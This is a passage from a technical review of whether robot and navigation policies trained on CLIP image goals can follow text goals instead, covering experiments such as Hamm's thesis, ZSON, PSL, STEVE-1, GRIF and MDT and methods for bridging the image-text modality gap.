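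Hamm trained 48 such policies on image goals and kept the two best, called A and B in the table. In the second row, a sentence describing the finished scene replaces the picture, and nothing else changes. The third row shows results after further training on text goals. In all three rows, the policy receives a single goal for the whole task.

| Goal | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 76% | 70% |
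| Sentence, no training on text | 25% | 34% |
| Sentence, after training on text | 45% | 52% |

Replacing image goals with text goals lowered policy A's score by 51 points and policy B's by 36. If each score is based on fifty attempts, as Hamm's later analysis of failures is, chance could shift it by about 12 points either way, so the drops are too large to be noise. Policy A scored higher than policy B with image goals but lower with text goals, which fits the pattern in ZSON's ablation, though two policies are too few to establish it.

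It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to the fourth premise, partly because Hamm chose the checkpoints for their success with pictures, which makes the picture scores higher than was typical for the policies. This bias is in the opposite direction to ZSON's. It may be large, because a policy's success on a given task changed by about 15 points on average from one saved checkpoint to the next.

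The sentence also contains less information than the picture. For instance, it specifies only which quarter of the table the cylinder should be in, while the picture shows its exact position.

A more basic problem is that CLIP hardly recognises these scenes. Hamm tested whether the vector of a rendered goal picture was closer to its own description than to the descriptions of other goals, and CLIP did about as well as random guessing. Matching pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, which is normal for CLIP, but mismatched pairs were just as close. Because even the first premise fails in this simulator, the experiment can't show how a policy would respond to text vectors that CLIP had matched well.

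The policies, then, succeeded with sentences surprisingly often. Some of this success may not depend on the goal. A policy that has copied an expert at a table with one drawer will sometimes close the drawer whatever the goal vector contains. As with ZSON, a test with a blank or wrong goal would help to settle this, but Hamm's comparison did not include one.

### What training on text recovered

Training on text goals brought policy A from 25% to 45% and policy B from 34% to 52%. The text encoder stayed the same, so the sentence vectors held the same information before and after this training. The gains therefore suggest that the policies had not used information available to them, which is a failure of the fourth premise. Some of the gain comes from picking the best checkpoint after text training, which Hamm did not do for the direct swap.

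The text-trained policies did better still, both reaching about 58%, when Hamm gave them one sub-goal for each skill instead of a single goal for the whole task. An existing method that takes the raw goal picture, without CLIP, scored 76%. The text policies had some extra help, since Hamm computed their sub-goals using exact scene data from the simulator. The text policies matched the raw-picture method at closing the drawer and beat it at closing the drawer and then pushing the cylinder (80% against 60%). They did much worse at pushing the cylinder and then opening the drawer (10% and 20% against 60%).

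Hamm also tried two ways to improve the text policies, and neither helped. One was to adapt CLIP's image encoder to the simulator by training a small number of additional weights on rendered frames and their descriptions. In batches of 128, this raised the share of frames matched to the right description from 1–2% to 14%. But the best policy built on the adapted encoder succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 58% for the original. It did as well or better on single sub-goals and worse on sequences of them. Better matching between images and text, which the first premise requires, did not improve control.

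The other idea was to train on pictures first and sentences second. If image and text goals were interchangeable, practice with pictures should give a policy a head start on sentences. But a policy with the same architecture as A that trained only on sentences did at least as well. It scored 56% against 45% with whole-task goals, and both policies scored 58% with one sub-goal per skill. This is weaker evidence against interchangeability than it seems, because Hamm froze part of the network after the picture stage, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

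To find out why the text-trained policies failed, Hamm looked through fifty attempts by the best version of policy A and sorted the 21 failures by hand.

| Kind of failure | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Goal error | 9 | The arm pushed the cylinder when the task involved the block (4), left the drawer alone after a successful push (4), or hovered over the block without grasping it (1) |
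| Control error | 5 | The arm reached the block but failed to grasp it (4), or never let go of it (1) |
| Scoring artefact | 5 | The arm reached the described goal, but the simulator's stricter geometric test rejected the result |
| Simulation fault | 2 | The scene started in the wrong state, or the arm froze |

Goal errors outnumber control errors, as one would expect if the goal vector were the weak point, but the two aren't always easy to tell apart. Hamm also describes the untouched drawer as a missed hand-off between two sub-goals, and no training recording showed two skills in a row. If the five scoring artefacts counted as successes, this policy's success rate would rise from 58% to 68%. All 21 failures come from a policy that had trained on text, so they don't show what goes wrong in the direct swap.

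The thesis covers only one simulated table, one CLIP model and two policies chosen from runs with a single random seed. Each task had few attempts, the scores come from the best checkpoints, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The fall from 76% and 70% to 25% and 34% is still the most direct measurement of the swap described here, and it is worth repeating in scenes that CLIP recognises.

### How a constant offset could mislead a policy

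The modality gap could cause a drop like this even if every text vector contained the right facts. The derivation below, which is not a published result, applies the toy case to the first layer of a policy. In the toy case, images have +0.6 on a modality coordinate, texts have −0.6, and a picture and its caption match on every other coordinate.

Suppose this layer is linear, so it multiplies the goal vector by a table of weights and adds a bias b. Let m be the goal's modality coordinate and c its content. Let w be the weights that multiply m, and V the weights that multiply c. The layer's output is

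z = V c + w m + b

For an image goal, m = 0.6, and for a text goal, m = −0.6. So

z_image = V c + (b + 0.6 w)

z_text = V c + (b − 0.6 w) = z_image − 1.2 w

Replacing an image embedding with a text embedding adds the same shift, −1.2 w, to the layer's output for every goal. When CLIP ranks captions, a constant that all candidates share cancels out. A policy receives only one goal vector, so the shift does not cancel.

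The shift would be harmless if w were close to zero, but training on images doesn't favor such a value. Since m is always 0.6 for image goals, only the sum b + 0.6 w affects what the policy does. A policy with a large w and a correspondingly smaller b therefore behaves the same on every image goal as one where w is zero. The final value of w depends mainly on its random starting value and on how far training moved the bias.

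Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero during training, doesn't solve the problem either. If the layer's b + 0.6 w must equal some value s, the solution with the smallest weights is b = 0.74 s and w = 0.44 s. A text goal then produces an offset of 0.47 s, about half the offset during training. Weight decay was also very weak in ZSON, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ according to Majumdar and colleagues.

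How much damage the shift does depends on the next step in the network. Suppose a unit followed by ReLU has a value of 0.5 when an image goal shows the block in the drawer and 0.1 when it shows the block on the table. If the unit's weight on the modality coordinate is 0.5, replacing the image goal with a text goal subtracts 0.6 from both values. They become −0.1 and −0.5, ReLU sets both to zero, and the unit no longer distinguishes the two goals. If the weight is 0.05, the values become 0.44 and 0.04, and the unit still distinguishes them.

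The toy case also suggests why a policy might still partly work with a text goal. With random weights, a layer responds about equally to changes of equal size in any direction. Replacing a picture with its caption moves the goal vector by 1.20, and replacing it with a picture of another goal moves it by 1.13, so before training the two changes disturb the layer about equally. Training can then strengthen the content weights V relative to w, because V helps the policy tell goals apart and w does not, and this makes the shift from picture to caption matter less.

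Real embeddings differ from the toy case in two ways. Image vectors vary a little along the gap direction, so training constrains w to some extent. Images and texts can also encode the same fact along different directions, as Koishigarina and colleagues found for attributes such as colour. The error then changes from goal to goal, and correcting a constant shift would not remove it. To separate this error from a constant shift, one could add the average difference between image and text vectors to each text goal before giving it to the policy. If success rose to the level reached with image goals, the constant shift would be the main problem. Hamm's comparison does not include this test.

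### Why finding a chair may be easier than moving a block

ZSON doesn't prove that navigation tolerates the swap better than manipulation does, because it reports no image-goal score on the same task. There are still good reasons to expect this when the goal is a category of object, such as a chair. CLIP's vector preserves the category better than any other part of a goal, and the robot can succeed by reaching any object in that category. Hamm's tasks depend on where things are, which the shared vector preserves poorly. For example, the block only counts as on top of the drawer unit if it is within 8 cm of a reference point and within 1 cm of the right height.

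Much of the skill in navigation is also the same for every goal. An agent has to get through doorways and look into new rooms whether it is looking for a sofa or a sink, and a damaged goal vector leaves these skills largely intact. The agent can also recover from a wrong turn, whereas in Hamm's tasks a cylinder pushed to the wrong place can block the drawer.

ZSON's failures partly fit this picture. In five searches for a desk, the agent never entered the room that had one, and three times it stopped near an ordinary table. In five searches for a bathtub, it failed twice because it didn't find the nearest bathroom. Many of these failures came from poor searching, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that some of the others came from confusing similar-looking objects.

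The variety of training goals may also matter. ZSON's goal photographs came from 800 homes, while all of Hamm's goal pictures show the same table with the same three objects. Pictures this similar are likely to have similar vectors. If two of them had a cosine similarity of 0.95, they would be only 0.32 apart, about a quarter of the distance between a picture and its caption in the toy case. The gap would then be large compared with the differences the policy needs to detect.

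If navigation is forgiving because categories are easy, it should become harder when the goal is one particular object. *GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) included such goals. Agents had to find 5 to 10 targets in a row, each given as a category name, a photograph of one particular object, or a description such as "a black leather couch next to coffee table". The methods tested did poorly on descriptions and photographs, particularly when they relied on CLIP features. Khanna and colleagues conclude that these features miss details that identify an object and its surroundings.

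GOAT-Bench trained its agents on all three kinds of goal, so it didn't test giving a text goal to a policy trained only on image goals. But the agents' trouble with photographs can't come from the gap between images and text. It suggests a problem with the third premise, that the vector keeps the facts needed to identify the goal.

### Policies that trained on both kinds of goal

Words can replace pictures with almost no loss in performance when a policy has learned from both. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a policy trained on instructions that mixed text with pictures of objects. In four tasks, the researchers replaced each object picture with a short description giving its colour and name. Success rates, which ranged from 92% to 100%, changed by at most half a percentage point.

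Like Hamm's, this comparison tests the same policy with both text and images, but the test is easier. The description only had to identify an object, while the rest of the instruction was already text, and the policy had learned to use words during training. The result shows that a policy can accept either text or images, but not that it will do so after training on images alone.

*GIFT* (2026) tests the reverse direction, giving image goals to a policy trained on language. It starts from CogACT, a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy that takes camera images and instructions and outputs actions. GIFT adapts this model to use a goal image alongside the instruction, and the adapted model succeeded in about 88% of grasping attempts. When the adaptation used only the goal image, training became unstable and success fell to 0% at both grasping and stacking. Even with some additional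 training, the goal image did not replace the language the model had learned to act on. This doesn't test CLIP's shared space directly, but it is further evidence that a policy comes to depend on the kind of goal it learned from.

The best recent result on GOAT-Bench does not use a shared vector for text and image goals. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tools for moving, mapping and keeping notes, with no training in navigation. The model receives the text or photograph itself and can compare it with what the camera shows. It found 83.7% of the targets, which were specified by name, description or photograph, and completed every target in 36.9% of the sequences. Much of this depended on memory, since the same model scored 18.6 points lower when it started each search without notes from earlier ones.

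## Converting a text goal into an image goal

A policy trained on image goals may do better with a text goal if another program first makes the text vector more like an image vector. The encoders don't change, and the policy usually doesn't either. Methods differ in how much they assume about the two kinds of vector. The simplest assumes that the difference between the image vector and the text vector is the same for every goal.

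### Shifting the text vector

If the difference is constant, adding it to each text vector is enough:

t′ = t + (μ_img − μ_txt)

Here μ_img and μ_txt are the average image and text vectors. In the toy case, the conversion moves the modality coordinate from −0.6 to +0.6 without changing the content, so the policy receives exactly the vector of the matching picture.

Centring, which is closely related to shifting, subtracts μ_img from every image vector and μ_txt from every text vector. The two methods are equivalent if the policy's first layer is linear, because the layer's bias can absorb the constant μ_img. But centring only works if the policy trained on centred image vectors, whereas a designer can apply a shift to a policy that is already trained.

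Sharma and Saxena found that the main gap direction was stable across datasets in 62 of 63 comparisons. A designer could therefore try estimating the shift from ordinary captioned photographs instead of robot data, though rendered robot scenes may not follow the same pattern.

*Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) goes slightly further than a constant shift and matches the spread of the vectors as well as their average. For each dimension d, with standard deviations σ, this amounts to

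t′_d = μ_img,d + (σ_img,d / σ_txt,d) · (t_d − μ_txt,d)

The paper is about captioning images with a model trained only on text, so an image embedding has to stand in for a text embedding, the reverse of the robot problem. Its correction treats each dimension separately, so it wouldn't help if images and texts encode colour along different directions. Fixing that would take at least a full matrix, like the one Koishigarina and colleagues trained.

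### Training with noise on the goal

The same captioning method adds Gaussian noise to each dimension to deal with the remaining gap. The equivalent in robotics is to add noise to the image vectors while training the policy, in the hope that the policy will still work when given a text vector, which is displaced from the image vectors.

A calculation with the toy case, which again is not a published result, suggests that adding noise to the goal vector in training would almost never produce anything like a text vector. In a goal vector of 1,024 numbers, like ZSON's, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0375 in each number has a typical length of 1.2, the same as the distance between a picture and its caption. But the noise points in a random direction, so it typically moves the modality coordinate by only 0.0375, while a text goal moves it by 1.2, or 32 times as far.

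Noise could still help by reducing the policy's weight w on the modality coordinate. The noise adds a random error proportional to w to the layer's output. Setting w to zero removes this error, and the bias can supply the constant instead. However, the extra squared error is only about 0.0014 w², so training may reduce w very slowly.

Few robot experiments seem to have tested shifts or noise. The captioning paper and Sharma and Saxena's study test them on other problems, so it is unknown how much a shift would have reduced the drop in Hamm's experiment.

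### Retrieving a matching image

Retrieval replaces the text vector with a real image vector. The designer stores a collection of image vectors, and the program picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the text vector. This can work despite the gap between text and image vectors because the right image only has to score higher than the others, which is what the contrastive loss trains.

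In *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested agents that had trained only on image goals, using both photographs and text descriptions of the same objects as goals. An agent had to find one particular object, such as a double bed with a beige bamboo frame. The image test had 1,000 episodes. For the text test, a vision-language model wrote a description of each object from an image of it.

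Sun and colleagues' agent, PSL, extends ZSON. It uses CLIP to encode the camera image as well as the goal, and a small network compares the two vectors. They made this change because, in a pilot study, an agent that saw only edges and outlines did well at image-goal navigation. An agent can apparently learn that task by matching the layout of a view without recognising the objects in it.

For text goals, Sun and colleagues stored about 100,000 image vectors from training, leaving out any too similar to one already in the collection. PSL receives a weighted average of these vectors, where the weights are a softmax over their similarities to the text.

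| Agent | Photograph | Description, raw text vector | Description, retrieved image vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSON | 14.6% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| PSL | 23.0% | 6.6% | 16.5% |

The 12.4% comes from a version of PSL without the new agent design, which should be close to ZSON but may have trained differently.

PSL did better than ZSON with photographs but worse with raw text vectors, probably because of PSL's comparison network. In training, this network compared two image vectors, which became similar when the agent faced its target. A text vector stays far from the camera image's vector even when the agent is looking at the right bed. Making a policy depend more on its goal can therefore make the modality gap more harmful.

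Retrieval recovered 9.9 of the 16.4 points that PSL lost with raw text. The program chose the retrieved vectors using only the text vector and a fixed collection, so they can't contain more information than the text vector about which bed the user wants. The gain must come from putting that information in a form the policy can use. This is strong evidence that the text vectors held useful information that PSL could not act on, which is a failure of the fourth premise. The remaining 6.5 points may be due to poor matches or details missing from the descriptions.

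Averaging keeps the result on the image side of the gap, because the stored vectors all come from images, but it can blur the goal. At a temperature of 0.01, a thousand pictures that each score 0.05 below the best match together get nearly seven times its weight. The average could then represent a typical bed instead of the one with the bamboo frame. Sun and colleagues still preferred averaging to using the single best match, which they say performs worse, citing earlier work on captioning.

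CLIP's ranking errors also affect retrieval. If CLIP can't distinguish "left of the sofa" from "right of the sofa", the program may retrieve a picture of the wrong arrangement, and the policy will treat it like any other image goal.

### Retrieving a body position

The retrieved goal can be a set of positions instead of an image vector. For *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Cachet, Dance and Sigaud generated 2.5 million arrangements of a simulated humanoid and a cube. They rendered each arrangement from three sides and averaged its image vectors. For a text such as "sitting on top of a box", the program finds the arrangement with the most similar vector. The policy then receives the positions of the body and the cube as its goal, with no embedding, so the modality gap can't affect it.

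Using three views avoids some false matches. From the front, a humanoid can appear to be holding a cube that is far behind it. When Cachet and colleagues selected arrangements by the front view alone, the average similarity to the text was 0.626 from the front but only 0.584 from the left. When they used three views, the averages were 0.615 from the front and 0.610 from the left.

They compared this method with policies trained on text vectors and tested on new descriptions. After some fine-tuning of the retrieved arrangements, the method did better on 205 of 256 tasks. But the measure was based on image-text similarity, so this doesn't show that a person would judge the tasks complete. The method did worse than the text-trained policies when the collection of arrangements came from random movements instead of a search for varied ones. It is also limited to goals with a fixed final pose,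 which rules out juggling, for example.

### Learning to map words to image goals

A designer with labelled examples can train a network to produce the goal vector. Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022), in *Zero Experience Required*, did this without CLIP. Their agent, ZER, learned image-goal navigation together with its own image encoder. They then froze both and trained a second encoder to turn object names into vectors near those of matching pictures. The loss for a picture x and a name g is

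1 − cos(x, g) if they match, and max(0, cos(x, g)) if they do not

Unlike InfoNCE, this loss directly penalises any distance between a matching pair. Training used about 14,000 pictures of objects, labelled by an automatic detector.

ZER's policy had never trained on object names, but it found named objects in Gibson 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.0% for an agent trained from scratch on that task for 20 million steps. Al-Halah and colleagues used the same method for hand-drawn sketches (11.4% success) and for the sounds that objects make (4.4%).

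The most comparable version of ZSON, with a small camera network and 72 training homes, reached 15.3% using raw CLIP text vectors. So a mapping trained for closeness did not beat CLIP's space, despite the gap between CLIP's text and image vectors. This is possibly because ZER's image encoder learned only from navigation, which Sun and colleagues' pilot study suggests doesn't require recognising objects, while CLIP's encoder had already learned about objects from captions. ZER also needs training examples for each new category, while ZSON accepts any words.

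### STEVE-1: generating a goal vector from text

The most developed example of a learned conversion is STEVE-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, borrowed the design from the image generator DALL·E 2. One model, the prior, turns a text into a plausible goal vector, and a policy then acts on that vector:

p(τ | y) = p(z | y) · p(τ | z)

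Here y is the text, τ is the agent's behaviour, and z is the vector of the last 16 video frames of that behaviour. Since τ determines z, the probability of τ given y is exactly p(z | y) · p(τ | z, y). The formula drops y from the second factor, which assumes that the text adds no information about the behaviour once z is known. This is close to the third premise, that z keeps every fact that matters.

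The vectors come from MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on YouTube videos of Minecraft and their captions. Its video encoder embeds each of 16 frames and combines the results into one vector, which can represent a short action as well as a final state.

Lifshitz and colleagues started from VPT, a model that had learned to play from 70,000 hours of video, and trained it further on 54 million frames, 39 million from human players and the rest from VPT models. The goals came from hindsight relabelling, in which the program picked moments 15 to 200 steps apart in a recording and used the MineCLIP vector at each one as the goal for the steps leading up to it. This additional training required no text and cost about 60 dollars.

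The policy passes the goal vector z through a linear layer and adds the result, Wz + b, to the features of each frame. A constant offset between text and video vectors would therefore add the same error to every frame. The prior is meant to prevent this by converting the text vector into a video vector.

The prior is a conditional variational autoencoder, a small network that learns to generate varied outputs for the same input. During training, one part compresses a video clip's vector into a random code, and another reconstructs the vector from the code and the text vector. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. When the prior is used, there is no clip, so the program draws a random code from that distribution and combines it with the text vector to generate a video vector. The randomness helps because many different clips fit "chop a tree", and a network trained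 to give a single best answer would tend to produce the average of their vectors.

Lifshitz and colleagues labelled 2,000 clips by hand, which together show less than half an hour of play. They added 8,000 instructions written by GPT-3.5, then used MineCLIP to find the five best-matching clips for each of the 10,000 texts. This gave them 50,000 more text-clip pairs, about 96% of the prior's examples. Some of these clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, and an agent given such a clip as its goal avoided breaking blocks. The researchers fixed this by taking the goal vector from slightly later in the recording.

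### How much the prior contributes

With text prompts, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without a goal. In half the playing time, it collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as a version of VPT trained on text. These results show that the whole system follows short instructions, but they don't show how much the prior contributed.

Lifshitz and colleagues do not report the obvious test, which is to give raw text vectors to the policy trained only on video. In their closest experiment, they trained policies on text vectors, either alone or mixed with video vectors, and then gave them raw text vectors in use. Both did worse than the video-trained policy with the prior. But labels were so scarce that even after adding automatically matched examples, only about 2% of the data had a text goal. The experiment therefore suggests that a small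 set of labels is more useful for training a prior than for training the policy. It doesn't show how badly the video-only policy would have failed with raw text vectors.

Lifshitz and colleagues also tested whether the prior only works for instructions like those it has seen. They removed every training instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of the total, and retrained the prior. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request. They conclude that MineCLIP handles most of the text interpretation, and that the prior only has to learn a fairly simple mapping from text vectors to video vectors.

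STEVE-1 often did better when its goal was a video clip instead of text. The prior may lose part of the text's meaning, but the clip also shows more precisely what to do. The comparison favours video because the researchers chose each clip by hand from the best matches for a text prompt.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. "Get dirt" yielded 9.2 blocks of dirt on average, while "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" yielded 26.7. Each average has a wide margin of error, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A list of similar phrases may cancel out the quirks of any one wording, much as averaging 80 prompt templates improved CLIP's classification. A poor result with a short text prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy could do with text.

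### Classifier-free guidance

Even with a suitable goal vector, STEVE-1's policy often ignored its goal and carried on with habits it had learned from VPT's training. Lifshitz and colleagues addressed this with classifier-free guidance, another technique from image generation. It changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves the goal vector alone. At each step, the policy scores the possible actions twice, once with the goal and once without it. The program then combines the scores:

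guided score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal

Guidance exaggerates the difference the goal makes. Suppose a goal raises the probability of swinging at a block from 10% to 20%. Guidance with λ = 6 would raise it to about 97%. Guidance requires a policy that can also act without a goal, so the researchers left out the goal 10% of the time in training.

Performance peaked at λ between about 5 and 7. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without it. These gains are larger than those from better prompts, so a weak response to text doesn't necessarily mean that the conversion failed. The policy may have received a good goal vector and given it too little weight. But guidance amplifies the effect of any goal vector, including any errors in it.

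### Goals given as sounds

Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024), in *STEVE-Audio*, used a prior to let the same policy take sounds as goals. They first trained a contrastive model on 25 hours of Minecraft video with its audio, keeping the underlying video and audio encoders frozen. This created a shared audio-video space, separate from the one the policy had learned to use. They then trained a prior to turn audio vectors from the new space into MineCLIP video vectors, so the policy needed no further training.

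The agent collected more with sounds than with text in five of six tasks, from 1.8 times as much wood to 17.7 times as much sand. In the sixth, it collected 0.7 times as much cobblestone. Each task had ten trials, and Lenzen and colleagues made little effort to improve their prompts. Longer prompts helped STEVE-1 a lot, so the comparison probably understates what text can do. Lenzen and colleagues suggest that sounds worked well because a sound in the game usually matches what is on the screen, while a YouTuber may be talking about something unrelated, such as asking viewers to like the video.

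Sound goals did much worse when the task was to place a block, because placing dirt sounds very similar to digging it up, and a prior can't restore a distinction that is missing from the original goal. Still, the success at collecting shows that the goal's encoder and the policy's encoder don't need to share an embedding space, as long as a prior can learn to translate between them.

### Generating a picture of the goal

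A program can also generate a whole picture of the goal and encode it as a vector with the policy's usual image encoder. *GIFT*, which adapts a vision-language-action model to use goal images, gives an image generator the robot's current view and a prompt for two side-by-side images, with the current view on the left and the same scene after the task on the right. During generation, the program blends features of the current view into the new picture to preserve the layout.

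Such a picture shows the robot's own table, whereas a retrieved image may show another room. This is a clear advantage for tasks like moving a block, where the exact surroundings matter. But Cachet and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even the best image editors struggled to match a given environment and instruction, and estimated that each picture would take at least 20 seconds. *GIFT*'s results do not show whether generated pictures can replace text goals, because its policy still receives the instruction.

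## Training a new shared space on robot data

The methods so far keep CLIP's shared space and translate between its two halves. The alternative is to retrain the space on robot recordings, so that a sentence and a picture get similar vectors when they correspond to the same behaviour. This gives up part of the original plan, because some of the recordings must come with sentences, and the policy usually trains on those sentences too. If such a policy succeeds, that is therefore not evidence that text goals work zero-shot. It does help to show what a policy needs to follow both kinds of goal, and how much of that CLIP provides.

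### Implicit and explicit alignment

In implicit alignment, one policy network trains on both image and text goals, and nothing else pushes their vectors together. LangLfP, which Lynch and Sermanet introduced in 2020, works this way. If a picture of a closed drawer and the sentence "close the drawer" come with the same recorded actions, giving them similar vectors is a convenient way to predict those actions. But the training loss only compares actions, so a large policy could also learn to respond correctly to two distant groups of vectors. Its training on pictures would then help little with new sentences.

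Explicit alignment adds a loss on the vectors themselves. BC-Z, a robot policy from 2021, adds a term for the cosine distance between an instruction's vector and the vector of a video of the task. That term reaches zero only when the two vectors point the same way, so it directly trains for closeness, the second premise. On its own, the term could be minimized by giving every goal the same vector, but the policy has to tell goals apart to predict the right actions. The other common choice is a contrastive term like CLIP's, which trains matched pairs to be more similar than mismatched pairs, but not necessarily close.

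### GRIF: matching an instruction with a change

Myers and colleagues call their system GRIF, and it is the most thorough test of explicit alignment on a real robot. Because instructions often describe a change, GRIF's image encoder h takes the start picture s₀ and the goal picture g together. The text encoder f takes the instruction ℓ, and the similarity between them is

C(s₀, g, ℓ) = cos( h(s₀, g), f(ℓ) )

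This replaces the similarity between picture and caption in the InfoNCE loss. Each instruction has to pick out its own pair of pictures from the batch, and each pair of pictures its own instruction. GRIF then freezes both encoders and trains the policy by behavioural cloning, which minimises

L = − Σ_labelled log π(a | s, f(ℓ)) − Σ_all log π(a | s, h(s₀, g))

The sum on the left covers only the 7,000 recordings with instructions, and the one on the right covers all 54,000.

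CLIP's image encoder accepts only one picture, so Myers and colleagues copied the weights W of its first layer and halved both copies. For two stacked pictures, the layer then computes

½ W s₀ + ½ W g = W · ½ (s₀ + g)

This is what the original layer would compute for the average of the two pictures, so the rest of the network receives values in the range it was trained on. Swapping the pictures doesn't change the result, so before fine-tuning the encoder gives the same vector for opening a drawer and closing it. It can learn the difference only from the labelled robot recordings.

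The choice of wrong answers also mattered. When batches were sampled at random, Myers and colleagues found that the encoders often matched instructions to pictures by scene rather than by task, the same shortcut as in the earlier colour example. They therefore filled half of each batch of 256 with recordings in storage order, which tends to keep recordings of one scene together. These batches train the encoders to tell apart tasks that are possible in the same scene, as a robot has to do.

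### Fifteen instructions on a real robot

The test used a small robot arm in three toy-kitchen scenes, with 15 instructions and five or ten attempts at each. The 2023 paper describes the instructions as unseen, but in a later article Myers and colleagues say some were novel and others were well represented in the training data. The table averages the success rates they list for each instruction.

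| Method | Goals in training | How the goal vectors align | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | pictures and text | contrastive term, starting from CLIP | 81% |
| BC-Z, adapted | pictures and text | cosine term | 45% |
| LangLfP, adapted | pictures and text | shared policy only | 30% |
| Frozen R3M | pictures and text | shared policy only, with a fixed picture encoder | 0% |
| Text only | text | no pictures to align | 0% |

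R3M is an image encoder that other researchers had trained for robots on captioned video. Myers and colleagues think it failed because it was frozen, so its image vectors could not move towards the language vectors while the policy trained. If they are right, sharing a policy isn't enough to align image and language goals, and at least the image vectors must be able to change.

GRIF outperformed the adapted BC-Z, but it was also the only method in the table that started from CLIP, so the result doesn't show that a contrastive term works better than a cosine term.

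Myers and colleagues' own results suggest that they go too far in concluding from the bottom row that a policy needs unlabelled recordings to follow new instructions at all. A version of GRIF trained only on the 7,000 labelled recordings still succeeded in 48% of attempts at the eight instructions in one scene. The text-only policy lacked CLIP and image goals as well as the unlabelled recordings, so its score of zero has several possible causes.

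### Which parts of GRIF matter

Myers and colleagues tested several reduced versions of GRIF on the same eight instructions, with ten attempts at each.

| Version of GRIF | Success | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74% | |
| Encoders and policy trained together | 71% | |
| No unlabelled recordings | 48% | fourth: the policy acts on the right facts with text |
| No alignment term | 41% | second: matching vectors are close |
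| No start picture | 41% (disputed) | third: the vector keeps the needed facts |
| No CLIP weights | 8% (disputed) | first: matching pictures and texts get similar vectors |

Adding the unlabelled recordings, which contain only image goals, raised success with text goals by 26 points. According to Myers and colleagues, the version trained without them was worse mostly at handling objects and still understood the instructions fairly well. So the policy applied what it had practised with image goals to text goals, which is the kind of transfer the fourth premise requires, though it had been trained on both kinds of goal.

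Without the alignment term, only the shared policy could align the encoders. This version still beat the adapted LangLfP, which scored 19% on these eight instructions. Myers and colleagues suspect that some of CLIP's original alignment survives joint training.

The two disputed scores conflict with the paper's main text, where the version without the start picture "fails almost completely". The detailed results instead give that version 41% and the version without CLIP weights 8%. The two column labels may be swapped. The adapted BC-Z supports this, because it resembled the version without CLIP weights in having an alignment term but no CLIP weights, and it scored 34% on these instructions. Either way, both changes did a lot of damage. It is unclear only whether the worse problem was a goal vector that left out the start or encoders that had learned too little about words and objects.

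GRIF's results do not include image goals for the same tasks, so they can't show whether text goals worked as well as image goals. With text goals, some policies reached for the wrong object, and some finished the right task and then started another. Myers and colleagues add that GRIF suits instructions about what to do better than instructions about how to do it, such as "pour the water slowly". A start image and an end image do not show how fast the water was poured.

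### One state, encoded under two goals

Reuss and colleagues also judged CLIP's alignment inadequate. They argue that CLIP favours static images and handles spatial relations and movement poorly, whereas a robot's goal depends on how the current state should change. They left CLIP frozen and aligned vectors later in the policy.

In the Multimodal Diffusion Transformer (MDT), a network combines the CLIP vector of the goal with features of the current camera images to produce a state embedding. When a moment in the data has an instruction, training computes this embedding twice, once with the goal picture and once with the instruction. A contrastive loss pulls the two embeddings together and pushes them away from the others in the batch. The CLIP vectors of the picture and the instruction can stay far apart, as long as the network maps them to similar state embeddings before it chooses actions.

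A second added loss trains the network to use the state embedding to fill in hidden parts of a camera image from three steps ahead. A picture and a sentence that describe the same goal should lead to the same near future, so this loss also favours similar embeddings for the two.

An encoder may be able to lower the contrastive loss without aligning the goals. Both embeddings encode the same camera image, so if the other examples in the batch come from different moments, the image alone could be enough to match the two embeddings.

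The two added losses brought moderate gains on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Reuss and colleagues kept the instructions for only 2% of its demonstrations. MDT succeeded in 68.5% of attempts with neither added loss, 73.1% with the contrastive loss, 70.0% with the prediction loss and 74.3% with both. An older transformer policy, trained with every demonstration labelled, did worse than MDT in three of the four task groups that could be compared. The policies differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling, but it suggests that a policy can learn from few labels.

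CALVIN is a simulated benchmark with labels for 1% of its data, in which the robot receives five instructions in a row. MDT completed an average of 4.41 instructions with both losses and 3.34 without them. The prediction loss helped more than the contrastive loss on this benchmark.

Reuss and colleagues also replaced CLIP's image encoder for goal pictures with a network that started from random weights, while keeping CLIP's text encoder. Goal pictures and instructions therefore started with no shared space. MDT still completed an average of 3.34 instructions without the added losses and 4.31 with them, compared with 3.34 and 4.41 when it used CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's alignment of images with text therefore made almost no difference once the policy had trained on both. GRIF's results with CLIP weights may have been different because its test included new instructions, while CALVIN has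 only 34 tasks and the policy trains on all of them.

Even with alignment, MDT did better with text goals than with goal pictures when completing sequences of tasks in a real toy kitchen. It was trained on 4.5 hours of recordings with 360 labels. With text goals, it finished the first task in 81% of attempts and averaged 1.56 tasks per sequence, compared with 38% and 0.56 with goal pictures. There were only 16 attempts for each kind of goal, but the difference is large, and it goes the opposite way from the drop in Hamm's experiment. Reuss and colleagues mention that the arm often blocked the cameras, which would also make goal pictures less informative, since they come from the same cameras.

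### Fine-tuning CLIP on videos of actions

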